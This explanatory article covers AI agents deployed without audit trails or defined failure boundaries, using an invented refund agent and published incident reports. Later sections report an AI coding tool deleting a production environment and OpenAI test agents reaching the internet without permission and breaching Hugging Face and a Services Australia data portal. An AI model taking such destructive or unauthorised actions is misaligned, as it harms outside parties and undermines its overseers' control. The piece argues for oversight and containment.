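# AI systems deployed without audit trails or defined failure boundaries: what the gaps are and how production teams close them

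## What audit trails and failure boundaries are

An audit trail is a chronological, protected record that lets someone else establish what a system did, under which configuration and on whose authority. A failure boundary is a set of decisions that a team makes before launch about what counts as a failure, how much a single failure may affect, and when the system must stop or pass the case to a person. Companies now let software built around large language models (programs that generate text in response to text) pay refunds, edit customer records and change code. Practitioners warn that many of these systems went into service with neither an audit trail nor a failure boundary. After a bad outcome, the company's staff may be unable to establish what happened or even agree on whether it was a failure.

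Conventional software also needs audit trails and failure boundaries, but it needs less of both because the same code and input give the same output. An engineer can usually rerun the program and reproduce the failure. *Production Checklist for Tool-Using AI Agents in Enterprise Apps* (Malandrino, 2026) lists repeatable output among the assumptions of ordinary operations work that break once the caller is a model with tools.

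### How a model-driven system works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can reach a database or a bank account only through the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. When a harness runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools, engineers call the whole system an AI agent.

On each turn of the loop, the harness assembles one long text: the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, whatever happened earlier in the conversation, and often a few documents that a search component retrieved from a policy manual or help center. The model uses this text to generate either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as a database query or a payment. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model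 again, until the model produces a final reply or the harness reaches a limit.

The running example is an invented retailer whose refund agent handles 10,000 customer conversations a day. Each conversation takes 8 model calls and 5 tool calls, or 80,000 model calls and 50,000 tool calls a day. The agent pays 3,000 refunds a day at an average of $40, or $120,000. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the harness fetches the returns policy, the model outputs a request for the order record, and the harness looks it up. A few steps later, the model outputs a payment request for $40, which the payment service executes. At this volume, no employee can read every conversation before the refund is paid.

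All 13 of those calls can succeed technically even when the refund is wrong. As Malandrino puts it, an HTTP 200, the code a web service returns when a request goes through, no longer means that the action was correct.

The cause of a wrong refund may also lie outside the code. According to Langfuse (2024), a vendor of tracing software, the assembled input determines what an agent does as much as the model does, so two runs with the same customer message can turn out differently because the surrounding text differed. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on telemetry from more than a thousand Datadog customers, similarly notes that a change of model, prompt or retrieved documents can change failure rates without an obvious code change. An engineer who checks only the refund agent's code history may find that nothing changed on the day the refunds went bad, even though someone in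 another department had edited the returns page.

### Log, trace and audit trail

People use these three terms loosely, and vendors group the first two under "observability", roughly the ability to see what a running system is doing from its outputs. The differences that matter here are who reads the record and why.

A log is any record of events that software writes while running. Engineers mostly write logs to help themselves find bugs. For the cracked kettle, the refund agent's log might hold a line with a time, the name of the payment service and the word "success". If the harness writes just one line per call, the log grows by 130,000 lines a day, with lines from many conversations interleaved.

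A trace links the records of one request or run and preserves which step led to which. When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the delegated work nests under the step that started it, as Langfuse describes, so an engineer can follow the steps as a tree. In the kettle conversation, a trace lets the engineer see that the payment request followed the policy lookup, and which policy text the harness had supplied by then. The team still uses traces for its own debugging, though, and they serve that purpose well enough even if the team keeps only one in ten, deletes them all after two weeks and lets any engineer edit them.

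An audit trail has a different reader: an internal auditor, a regulator, a court, anyone with reason not to take the team's word. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define it as a "chronological, tamper-evident, context-rich ledger of lifecycle events and decisions". "Tamper-evident" means that a reader can detect later alteration or deletion of records, though nothing prevents it. Their definition joins two kinds of material that companies usually keep apart:

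- *Technical provenance* covers the models, data, training and evaluation runs, deployments and monitoring, down to the prompt templates and settings in force at a given time.
- *Governance records* cover approvals, waivers (permission to deviate from a standard control, within a stated time or scope) and attestations (statements that someone makes and stands behind, for instance that an evaluation was complete). Each carries the name of the person who decided, the reason and the scope.

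Developers' tools already capture much of the technical half of an audit trail, but the governance half is missing. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of an invented bank whose chat assistant answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. To review the case, the bank needs to know which model version was serving that channel that day, which prompt template and settings it used, which groups of customers had access, who had approved the release, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. They argue that in many companies these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They offer the scenario as motivation, and it doesn't show how many companies have this problem.

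They also say that an audit trail establishes sequence and structure but not cause. The bank would still have to analyze logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice, but it would no longer have to reconstruct the versions and approvals from memory.

An engineer can learn from the log that the kettle refund was paid, and from the trace what happened before it. Only an audit trail would let an outsider confirm that a named manager had authorized the agent to pay this kind of refund under this version of the prompt, and that nobody had altered the record since. Infosecurity Magazine makes the same distinction for security, noting that a team can often state what an agent is allowed to do without being able to prove what it did. It proposes a simple test in which a team picks one consequential action that a production agent took last week and tries to account for it using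 only existing records.

### What practitioners mean by a failure boundary

"Failure boundary" has no settled definition. Practitioners use it, or something close to it, for at least three different decisions.

One kind of failure boundary determines when a system should act alone, when it should flag its output for a person and when it should abstain. Educative's *Defining Failure Boundaries and When to Abstain*, a lesson for programmers, uses the term in this sense and draws the line by how severe an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. The lesson rejects the model's stated confidence as a guide because the model produces that number by predicting text, just as it produces the answer, and nothing has checked the number against reality. An interview with the IEEE Computer Society, however, lists low-confidence outputs among the possible triggers for human intervention, along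 with cost thresholds, sensitive resources and actions with a large operational impact. The two positions are compatible if the confidence score comes from a separate check, but a team that asks the model how sure it is has the problem the lesson describes.

Others use "failure boundary" to mean the line between right and wrong output. Malandrino asks for "testable boundaries" and wants a team to write down measurable success and failure criteria before it chooses any tools. PromptLayer, a vendor, gives an example similar to the refund agent. A support agent may draft refund requests but not issue refunds, and it must escalate when a customer asks for more than $50, reports fraud, requests a cancellation or disputes a charge. Engineers can write a test case for each of those rules, but not for an instruction to "handle refunds carefully".

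The remaining sense is how far damage can spread, usually called the "blast radius". According to the design pattern *Blast Radius Containment*, the designer should declare the most a system can affect before deployment: which data, which users and which actions, with what limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the limits as nested layers, from a sandbox around the running process, through restrictions on files and network access, out to rate limits and budget caps. The layers are there partly because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. A tighter sandbox also rules out some useful work. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) sorts the places where containment can break into five boundaries, including those between user and agent, between agent and tool, and between one agent and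 another. Its central claim is that enforcing these boundaries through the system's structure, rather than through instructions in a prompt, improves safety.

Instructions in a system prompt do not define a failure boundary. tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, reports that when teams are asked what an agent must never do without approval, they typically either say they haven't thought about it yet or list instructions from the system prompt. The blog treats these as the same reply. It relies only on its writer's experience, but the reasoning is sound, because a prompt is input text and a model may not follow it.

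"Failure boundary" serves here as an umbrella term for three decisions, each with its own name.

| Part | Definition | On the refund agent | Related terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure criterion | A testable statement of which outputs or actions count as wrong, and how many are tolerable | A refund on an order outside the return window counts as wrong | Success and failure criteria, testable boundaries |
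| Containment limit | An enforced bound on how much one failure can affect, in money, records, users or time | The payment code refuses to exceed a fixed total of refunds per hour | Blast radius, sandbox, budget cap |
| Handover rule | The condition under which the system must stop, decline or pass the case to a person | A customer who reports fraud goes to an employee | Abstention, escalation, red line |

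A team can easily have one of these and lack the others. Suppose the retailer caps the size of a single refund and does nothing else. The agent could pay 3,000 wrong refunds of $40 in a day, $120,000 in all, without exceeding the cap, and nobody would have a basis for calling them wrong. If the retailer instead defines failure carefully but sets no containment limit, it learns exactly how many refunds were wrong only after it has paid them. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) assumes that agents will fail and examines how well the architecture keeps those failures from damaging the company. This is separate from how often agents fail, and improving the model does not resolve it.

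### Fault, error and failure

These ideas predate language models and come from dependability theory, the branch of computing that studies when people can justifiably trust a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary and distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or hypothesized cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time before an input activates it.

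Suppose the retailer shortens its return window but leaves the old policy page in the index that the refund agent searches. The stale page is a fault. It does no harm until a customer asks about a late return and the harness retrieves it. The model's input then contains a wrong rule, which is an error. The error may not lead to a failure, for example if the order lookup shows that the customer never paid and the conversation ends without a refund. But if the model outputs a payment request and the money goes out, the service has deviated from correct behavior, which is a failure. The failure may also spread. Avižienis and colleagues explain that when one component fails, its failure is an external fault for any component that relies on it, and the sequence starts again. Here, the retailer's accounting system books a refund that should not exist.

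Under the 2004 definition, a service can fail because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the retailer's written rules don't mention final-sale items and the agent refunds one, the lack of a rule against it does not make the refund correct.

A system without a written specification can still do the wrong thing, but it is hard to establish that it did, because people can judge it only by the intention behind it, and they understand that intention differently. Suppose the system refunds a long-standing customer who returns a lamp two days late. The support manager may see good service, the finance department a breach of policy, and the engineer a conversation that completed without an exception. Each can be right about the system's purpose, since nobody wrote it down. A specification would not end every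 such argument, but it would move most of them to before the launch, when they are easier to resolve.

It would also let the retailer count failures. Besides defining dependability as justified trust, Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it keeps the frequency and severity of its failures within acceptable limits. Under this second definition, a dependable system may fail, as long as someone has specified how often and how badly. If 1 percent of the agent's refunds are wrong, that is 30 refunds and about $1,200 a day. Whether that is acceptable is a business decision that logging can't settle, so the failure criterion in the table includes a tolerable number as well as a description of what is wrong.

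The same paper distinguishes signaled from unsignaled failures. A failure is signaled when a mechanism checks whether the delivered service is correct and raises a warning. Without a criterion, there is nothing to check against, so a wrong refund goes out unsignaled while every technical indicator stays normal. The checks can also fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. The other two parts of a failure boundary have a precedent in what Avižienis and colleagues call a "fail-controlled" system, one designed to fail only in specified ways and only to an acceptable extent, for example by halting when it would otherwise deliver erratic results.

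### How common the gaps are

Nobody seems to have measured either gap directly. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 contain indirect measures, and companies that sell logging or tracing products ran several of those surveys.

The highest adoption figure comes from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*. LangChain, which sells an agent observability and evaluation product called LangSmith, collected 1,340 responses in a public survey over two weeks in November and December 2025. Of the respondents' organizations, 89 percent had "some form of observability" for their agents, and 62 percent had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among respondents with agents in production, the figures were 94 and 71.5 percent, so more than a fifth of this group have some form of observability but cannot follow a run step by step. The sample leans toward technology companies (63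 percent) and small companies (49 percent had fewer than 100 people), and people who answer a toolmaker's survey probably care more about tooling than most.

A team could also truthfully say it has observability if it writes model outputs to a file and deletes it days later. The published results don't cover how long organizations keep their records, whether anyone can alter them, whether they include approvals, or whether teams have written down what counts as a failure. The closest proxy for a failure criterion is that 52.4 percent run offline evaluations on test sets, which usually requires someone to have decided what a good result looks like. Among those with agents in production, 22.8 percent were not evaluating at all.

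For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 deployment teams between April and November 2025. Only 86 of the 306 survey responses described systems in production or pilot use. The main results rest on those 86, and individual questions drew fewer answers still. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs), relying instead on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between live versions. These teams may still have had failure criteria, but a criterion that exists only as an expert's reaction to each output is hard to test and harder to audit.

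The same study is more encouraging about handover to people. Of 60 deployed systems, 68 percent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent of the 31 that reported their evaluation methods relied on people to check outputs. The refund agent, with 13 model and tool calls per conversation, might exceed 10 steps, depending on how one counts a step. Formal accountability ranked lower among practitioners' concerns, with 17 percent putting compliance first among their development challenges and 3 percent governance, compared with 38 percent for core technical performance. Corporate gifts supported the study, including some from IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, both of which also had staff among its authors. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. They sought out teams whose agents had reached real users, so the results may well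 make the field look better than it is.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 fields of information for each of 30 widely used agents, drawn from public documents and correspondence with developers, as of the end of 2025. Ten of the 30 provide detailed traces of their actions. Twelve give users no way to monitor usage, or only notify them when they reach the rate limit. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine of the agents. They did not test the products, and only 4 of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some controls that appear to be missing may exist but be undocumented. A retailer that builds on such a platform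 may also add its own controls. Even so, buyers have to choose using much the same public information.

Dynatrace (2026), which sells an observability platform, reported that nearly half of organizations in a survey discard logs or never collect them, and that this group excludes an average of 86 percent of its log data to manage costs and system limitations. The announcement also gives the 86 percent figure without limiting it to that group, so it can be misread as an average for all organizations. Dynatrace's *AI is rewriting the rules of modern log management* (2026), a summary of the same findings, puts the group at 50 percent and describes the figures as estimates. If the other half kept everything, the average across all respondents would be about 43 percent. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey in January and February 2026 among 450 senior leaders at enterprises with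 revenue of at least $750 million. The question covered all of their logs, so the results don't show how much of the excluded data came from AI agents, and much of it may be repetitive server output of little value.

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), another vendor survey, found that 42 percent of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16 percent of unregulated ones. These figures are weak evidence of a gap, because an enterprise that plans to add approvals may have none today or may be improving what it has. The difference between the two groups is more informative, and it suggests that enterprises build the governance half because they expect an outside reader.

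The people who control a company's logs often don't have investigators in mind. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*, a report on the Dynatrace survey, says that platform or cost-control teams with spending targets to meet usually decide which logs to collect and delete. The investigators who need those logs after an incident often work in a different department, and may not learn which ones were deleted until they look for them.

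## Why undefined failure boundaries make incidents hard to diagnose

A team that kept all its logs can still fail to diagnose an incident, because logs list events without marking which were wrong. Suppose the refund agent starts paying for returns that arrive after the retailer's deadline. The payments go through normally, so no alarm goes off. Weeks later, the finance department notices that refunds are up. Nobody defined which refunds count as wrong, so the engineers can't count them by day to find out when the problem began and which change came just before it. If nothing limits what the agent can touch, they also have to check orders, prices and customer accounts for damage. Eventually they find an outdated policy page, an overly broad permission and a recent prompt edit, each owned by a different department that can plausibly blame the other two.

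Published incidents support most of this sequence, but few show all of it, and the companies involved wrote much of the evidence.

### Wrong answers that raise no alarm

Most monitoring tools track slow responses and error codes, so they work well when a failure produces errors. In an undated write-up, OpenAI traced one outage to a configuration rollout that used up capacity in shared infrastructure. Its coding service, Codex, wrongly rejected requests with HTTP 429 ("too many requests"), and some ChatGPT users had trouble logging in. An engineer can plot such error codes minute by minute to see when the incident began.

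*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), presented at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, describes a failure that left no such mark. Like the refund agent, the system retrieved documents for its model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Its search component represented each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looked for documents whose numbers were close to those of the question. A rebuild of the search index changed how the system scaled these numbers. Similarity scores shifted, the search component passed on irrelevant documents, and the model wrote confident, wrong answers from them. Every component passed its health check because the model was still receiving documents and returning text. The system's F1, a quality score, dropped from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for 11 days.

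F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the items a system returned that were right, and recall is the share of all the right items that the system returned. F1 is their harmonic mean, which leans toward the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 0.59 can come from precision and recall of 0.59 each, or from precision of 0.45 and recall of 0.86. So the drop shows that the system got much worse, but doesn't show whether it produced more wrong items or missed more right ones. Computing F1 also requires questions with known correct answers, so the team must have had at least part of a failure criterion at some point, but apparently didn't apply it to the running system during those 11 days.

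The case illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how often it occurs. Paul and Nandy sorted 150 incidents from open-source projects and anonymized companies into 23 failure modes, but their six slides cover the method in only a few lines. They don't report how they selected the incidents, how many came from each source, or how well independent readers agreed on the categories. They attribute the largest share of silent degradation in their data to failures between components but don't give a count. They also give percentages for several remedies, with just as little detail.

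A larger and more careful study supports this. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, including hundreds of thousands related to generative AI and an equal number from other cloud services. Engineers or customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of the others. In 14.5 percent of a smaller set of high-severity incidents that the researchers analyzed in depth, the main symptom was what they call "invalid inference", meaning that the service returned a result without an error, but the output was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned.

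Some of the gap between 38.3 and 13.7 percent is probably due to the products being new rather than to language models themselves. Chen and colleagues found that 45.9 percent of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The generative AI services had about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with about 74 for other services. The data end in early 2024 and cover services that host models, whereas the retailer builds an agent on top of such a service. An incident database also contains only the failures that someone noticed and filed. If wrong answers are easier to miss than outages, their true share is higher than 14.5 percent.

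### Dating the start of an incident

The invented retailer's agent pays 33,000 refunds, worth $1.32 million, in eleven days. If a rebuilt policy index raised the share of wrong refunds from 1 percent to 5 percent and nobody noticed for eleven days, the agent would pay 1,650 wrong refunds (about $66,000) instead of 330 (about $13,200).

If the retailer still has the records and a written rule for what makes a refund wrong, an employee can go back and grade 200 refunds from each day. The number of wrong refunds in the daily sample would rise noticeably on the day of the rebuild, from about 2 to about 10. Without a rule, graders would disagree over cases like the lamp that came back two days late, and their disagreement could easily hide the jump.

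Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had much better tools than a typical retailer, but in the summer of 2025 it still took weeks to work out when each of its faults began and tell them apart. Users began reporting worse answers in early August. These reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists three separate infrastructure faults that overlapped.

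| Fault | Period in 2025 | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From August 5; first fix on September 4 | 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31 |
| A server misconfiguration corrupted output, for example with Thai characters in an English answer | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2; no share given |
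| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | From August 25 or 26; rollbacks on September 4 and 12 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share given |

The August 31 peak came from a fourth change, a routine adjustment rather than a bug. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which sent many more of them to the wrong ones. Complaints spiked that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them with what looked like a standard operation. An investigator who dated the incident by the spike in complaints would have put its start more than three weeks late and suspected the wrong change.

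A fault that affects a small share of requests can also reach a large share of users. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If a provider randomly misrouted 0.8 percent of the refund agent's model calls, the chance that a conversation of 8 calls contained at least one bad one would be 1 − 0.992⁸, or about 6 percent, which is about 620 conversations a day. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. If every conversation stayed on one server, only about 80 a day would be affected, but all 8 calls in each would be bad. Depending on the routing, the same fault would give the retailer either scattered odd replies or a small group of furious customers, even though the retailer had changed nothing.

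Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and it released changes to small groups first. By its own account, the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final answer can pass even when something went wrong along the way. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic had no clear way to link online complaints to particular changes. It lacked a measure sensitive enough to tell a working implementation from a broken one. It said it had since developed such evaluations and would run them continuously on production systems.

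Privacy controls also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. The retailer may face the same conflict, since its refund conversations contain names, addresses and complaints. A failure criterion that software can check against the order record eases the problem somewhat, because the software can flag suspicious refunds without an employee reading every conversation.

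The compiler bug was hard to reproduce even after engineers suspected it, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there to protect users. That was a sensible precaution, but it left open whether the bug had ever affected that model.

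Anthropic's public description of the incident changed as the investigation went on. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a September 9 notice that listed two resolved issues, one affecting Sonnet 4 and the other affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On September 12, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), the company's log of the incident, added Opus 3 to the second issue. The postmortem covering all three faults came out on September 17. A customer that closed its investigation after the first notice would have missed part of the explanation.

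Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it told the model in the system prompt to keep its text short. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither staff use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems.

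The March 4 change is the most instructive of the three because it contained no bug. Anthropic's tests had shown that the new setting slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, and the company accepted that tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7, calling the change "the wrong tradeoff". Engineers can find a coding error by reading code, but to call this setting a failure, someone had to decide how much quality the company would give up for speed. The prompt instruction raised a similar question. Anthropic's evaluations showed no regressions over several weeks before release, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop.

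Some investigations find no main cause. After users reported that Codex had got worse, Tibo and OpenAI's Codex team found no single large issue that would explain a consistent degradation (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025). They attributed the reports to a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behavior, some encouraged by new features. That explanation may well be right, but it means the reported decline had no single start date, and the team could test the users' claim only against whatever record it had of Codex's past performance.

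### Every connected system becomes a suspect

Once the engineers have a start date, they can look for changes just before it. The cause may lie outside the code, so they need to check the model provider, the system prompt, the policy index, the order database, the harness and the payment service. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty in the services that host models, where unexpected output can stem from faulty hardware, misconfiguration, code defects or misuse. In one example, defective graphics processors handled requests incorrectly and produced gibberish, which most people would take for a problem with the model.

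In one study of high-severity incidents, no type of cause dominated. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2 percent, configuration for 24.5 percent, code bugs for 21.5 percent, incorrect use by customers for 14.1 percent and operator error for 12.7 percent. An engineer who knows only the symptom therefore has little basis for deciding where to look first.

The generative AI incidents also took longer to mitigate, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65 for other services. Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish real durations, so only the ratio, about 1.7 to 1, is meaningful. (Elsewhere they give a ratio of 1.83, which doesn't match these averages.) The difference held for every kind of fix. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to the difficulty of finding root causes, but also to immature monitoring and to fixes that took more work. The data don't separate these explanations.

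A company can also close an incident quickly while knowing very little about what caused it. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the high-severity incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6 percent by changing code. Under tight deadlines, they often prefer to roll back a change or improvise a fix that removes the symptom. Another 19.7 percent of incidents resolved on their own.

Containment limits reduce what engineers have to investigate after an incident, but only partly. Suppose the refund agent can read orders but not edit them, and can send refunds only to the card the customer originally used. If those limits held, the engineers can rule out altered orders and payments to strangers. They still don't know why the agent paid late returns, because the limits don't affect whether the policy page was out of date. The limits help most with tracing consequences. If the agent could edit orders,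 a wrong edit on Monday might cause a wrong refund on Thursday, so the engineers would have to check the order database both for damage and for a possible cause.

Monitors with a defined condition also help with routing. In the Microsoft data, 90.7 percent of the generative AI incidents that monitors detected went to the right team on the first attempt, compared with 85.7 percent of those that people reported, partly because the monitor's alert named the failing service. The gap is small, and some incidents need several teams anyway, but each transfer means another team has to start from the symptom.

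### When the parties dispute the cause

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage involving its own AI coding tool, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a *Financial Times* account based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The tools involved reportedly had an operator's permissions, and The Decoder adds that AWS did not require a second person to review such changes at the time. The outage mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

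In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and rejected the claim that AI was responsible. It described the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one service, a tool for analyzing cloud costs, in one of 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action.

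The two sides also disagree about a second event. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that AI tools had caused at least two production outages in recent months. Amazon calls the claim of a second event that affected AWS entirely false. Outsiders have no public record of either event to check these accounts against.

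On the December interruption, however, the two accounts are mostly compatible. In dependability theory's terms, the overly broad role (a role is a set of permissions) was a dormant fault, and the tool activated it by deleting the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI-caused outage on humans* concedes this but replies that an AI agent did it in this case. The disagreement is about which part of this sequence to call the cause, and the answer affects whose product looks bad and which department has to change something.

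An earlier decision about responsibility could have settled this kind of argument, which facts alone won't settle. If AWS had already had a written rule that no tool may delete a production environment without a second person's approval, investigators would have had the narrower question of whether someone waived the rule or the system failed to enforce it. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with other safeguards, saying it did so to learn from the event and not because the impact was large. The review is a handover rule that applies equally well to a careless engineer and a coding tool.

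### Warning signs that nobody connected

OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 happened during testing and training, not in a customer product. They are still relevant to production teams because the public dates show that staff noticed early signs of a failure but did not treat it as one.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet without permission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. The agents went on to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main part of that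 intrusion began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another internal alert went off on July 19 about unusual activity involving account identities, and that OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on July 21.

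The discovery came 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the May observation. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The June decision may have looked better at the time. A company that runs a great many evaluations presumably receives many alerts, and none of these accounts gives the number that staff rightly dismissed. The accounts also don't describe a written rule for when an evaluation had to stop. If OpenAI had one, it allowed the on-call staff to let this evaluation continue.

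A second incident from the same summer took longer to surface. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance system Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages released by the Australian government to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12, about eight weeks later. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, and agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily inbox check. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no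 evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

OpenAI took eight weeks to detect the access and another four to report it. These were separate problems, because detection depended on someone looking through old runs, while reporting depended on someone deciding whom to tell and how much to establish first. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A handover rule that named the recipient and the deadline would have removed that choice.

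Once a company can no longer assume that a limit held, the amount of activity it has to check grows quickly. OpenAI found the Medicare access during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Kwon said the company was checking tests going back to November 2025 for other breaches. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and told the same inquiry that it had found none.

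### Can a team list every failure in advance?

People who build these systems might object, with good support, that no team can list in advance everything an open-ended system may get wrong. Chen and colleagues describe three ways to detect invalid output: ask the model to judge its own answer, train a second model on examples labeled by people, or generate several answers and compare them. They consider none of the three fully effective or cost-efficient. The March 2026 bug in Claude Code got through multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic staff, and engineers then needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

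The objection is strongest when it concerns causes, since nobody at the retailer could reasonably have predicted that a rebuilt index would scale its embeddings differently. But a failure criterion describes outcomes. A refund on an order outside the return window is wrong whether the cause was the index, the prompt or a defective processor. The refund agent can go wrong for many reasons, but it can take only a limited number of actions with the retailer's money, and the team can write rules for most of them without predicting the causes.

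Coding assistants and general chatbots are harder to check because there is no order record to compare an answer against. When users told Anthropic that Claude Code felt less intelligent, the company had no such record to consult. The best a team can do is grade a sample of responses regularly, compare the results with an earlier baseline, and decide in advance how large a drop it will accept. This will miss some failures. A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests may be indistinguishable from noise in any sample a team can afford to grade, and it seems unfair to blame a team for missing one for a few weeks.

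The objection is a much weaker excuse for missing containment limits and handover rules, since neither requires anyone to predict how a failure will happen. AWS could require a second person to approve changes to production without foreseeing that Kiro would choose to delete an environment. OpenAI already knew that its agents were not supposed to reach the internet. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and triggers an alarm when they interact with the internet in a way they shouldn't. He said this allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, compared with about twelve weeks for the Medicare portal. That is the company's own account of one case, and by then it had also changed its policy on notifying victims and come under close political scrutiny, which may also explain the faster alert.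 Still, OpenAI could have written down the condition that triggers the alarm before the first incident.

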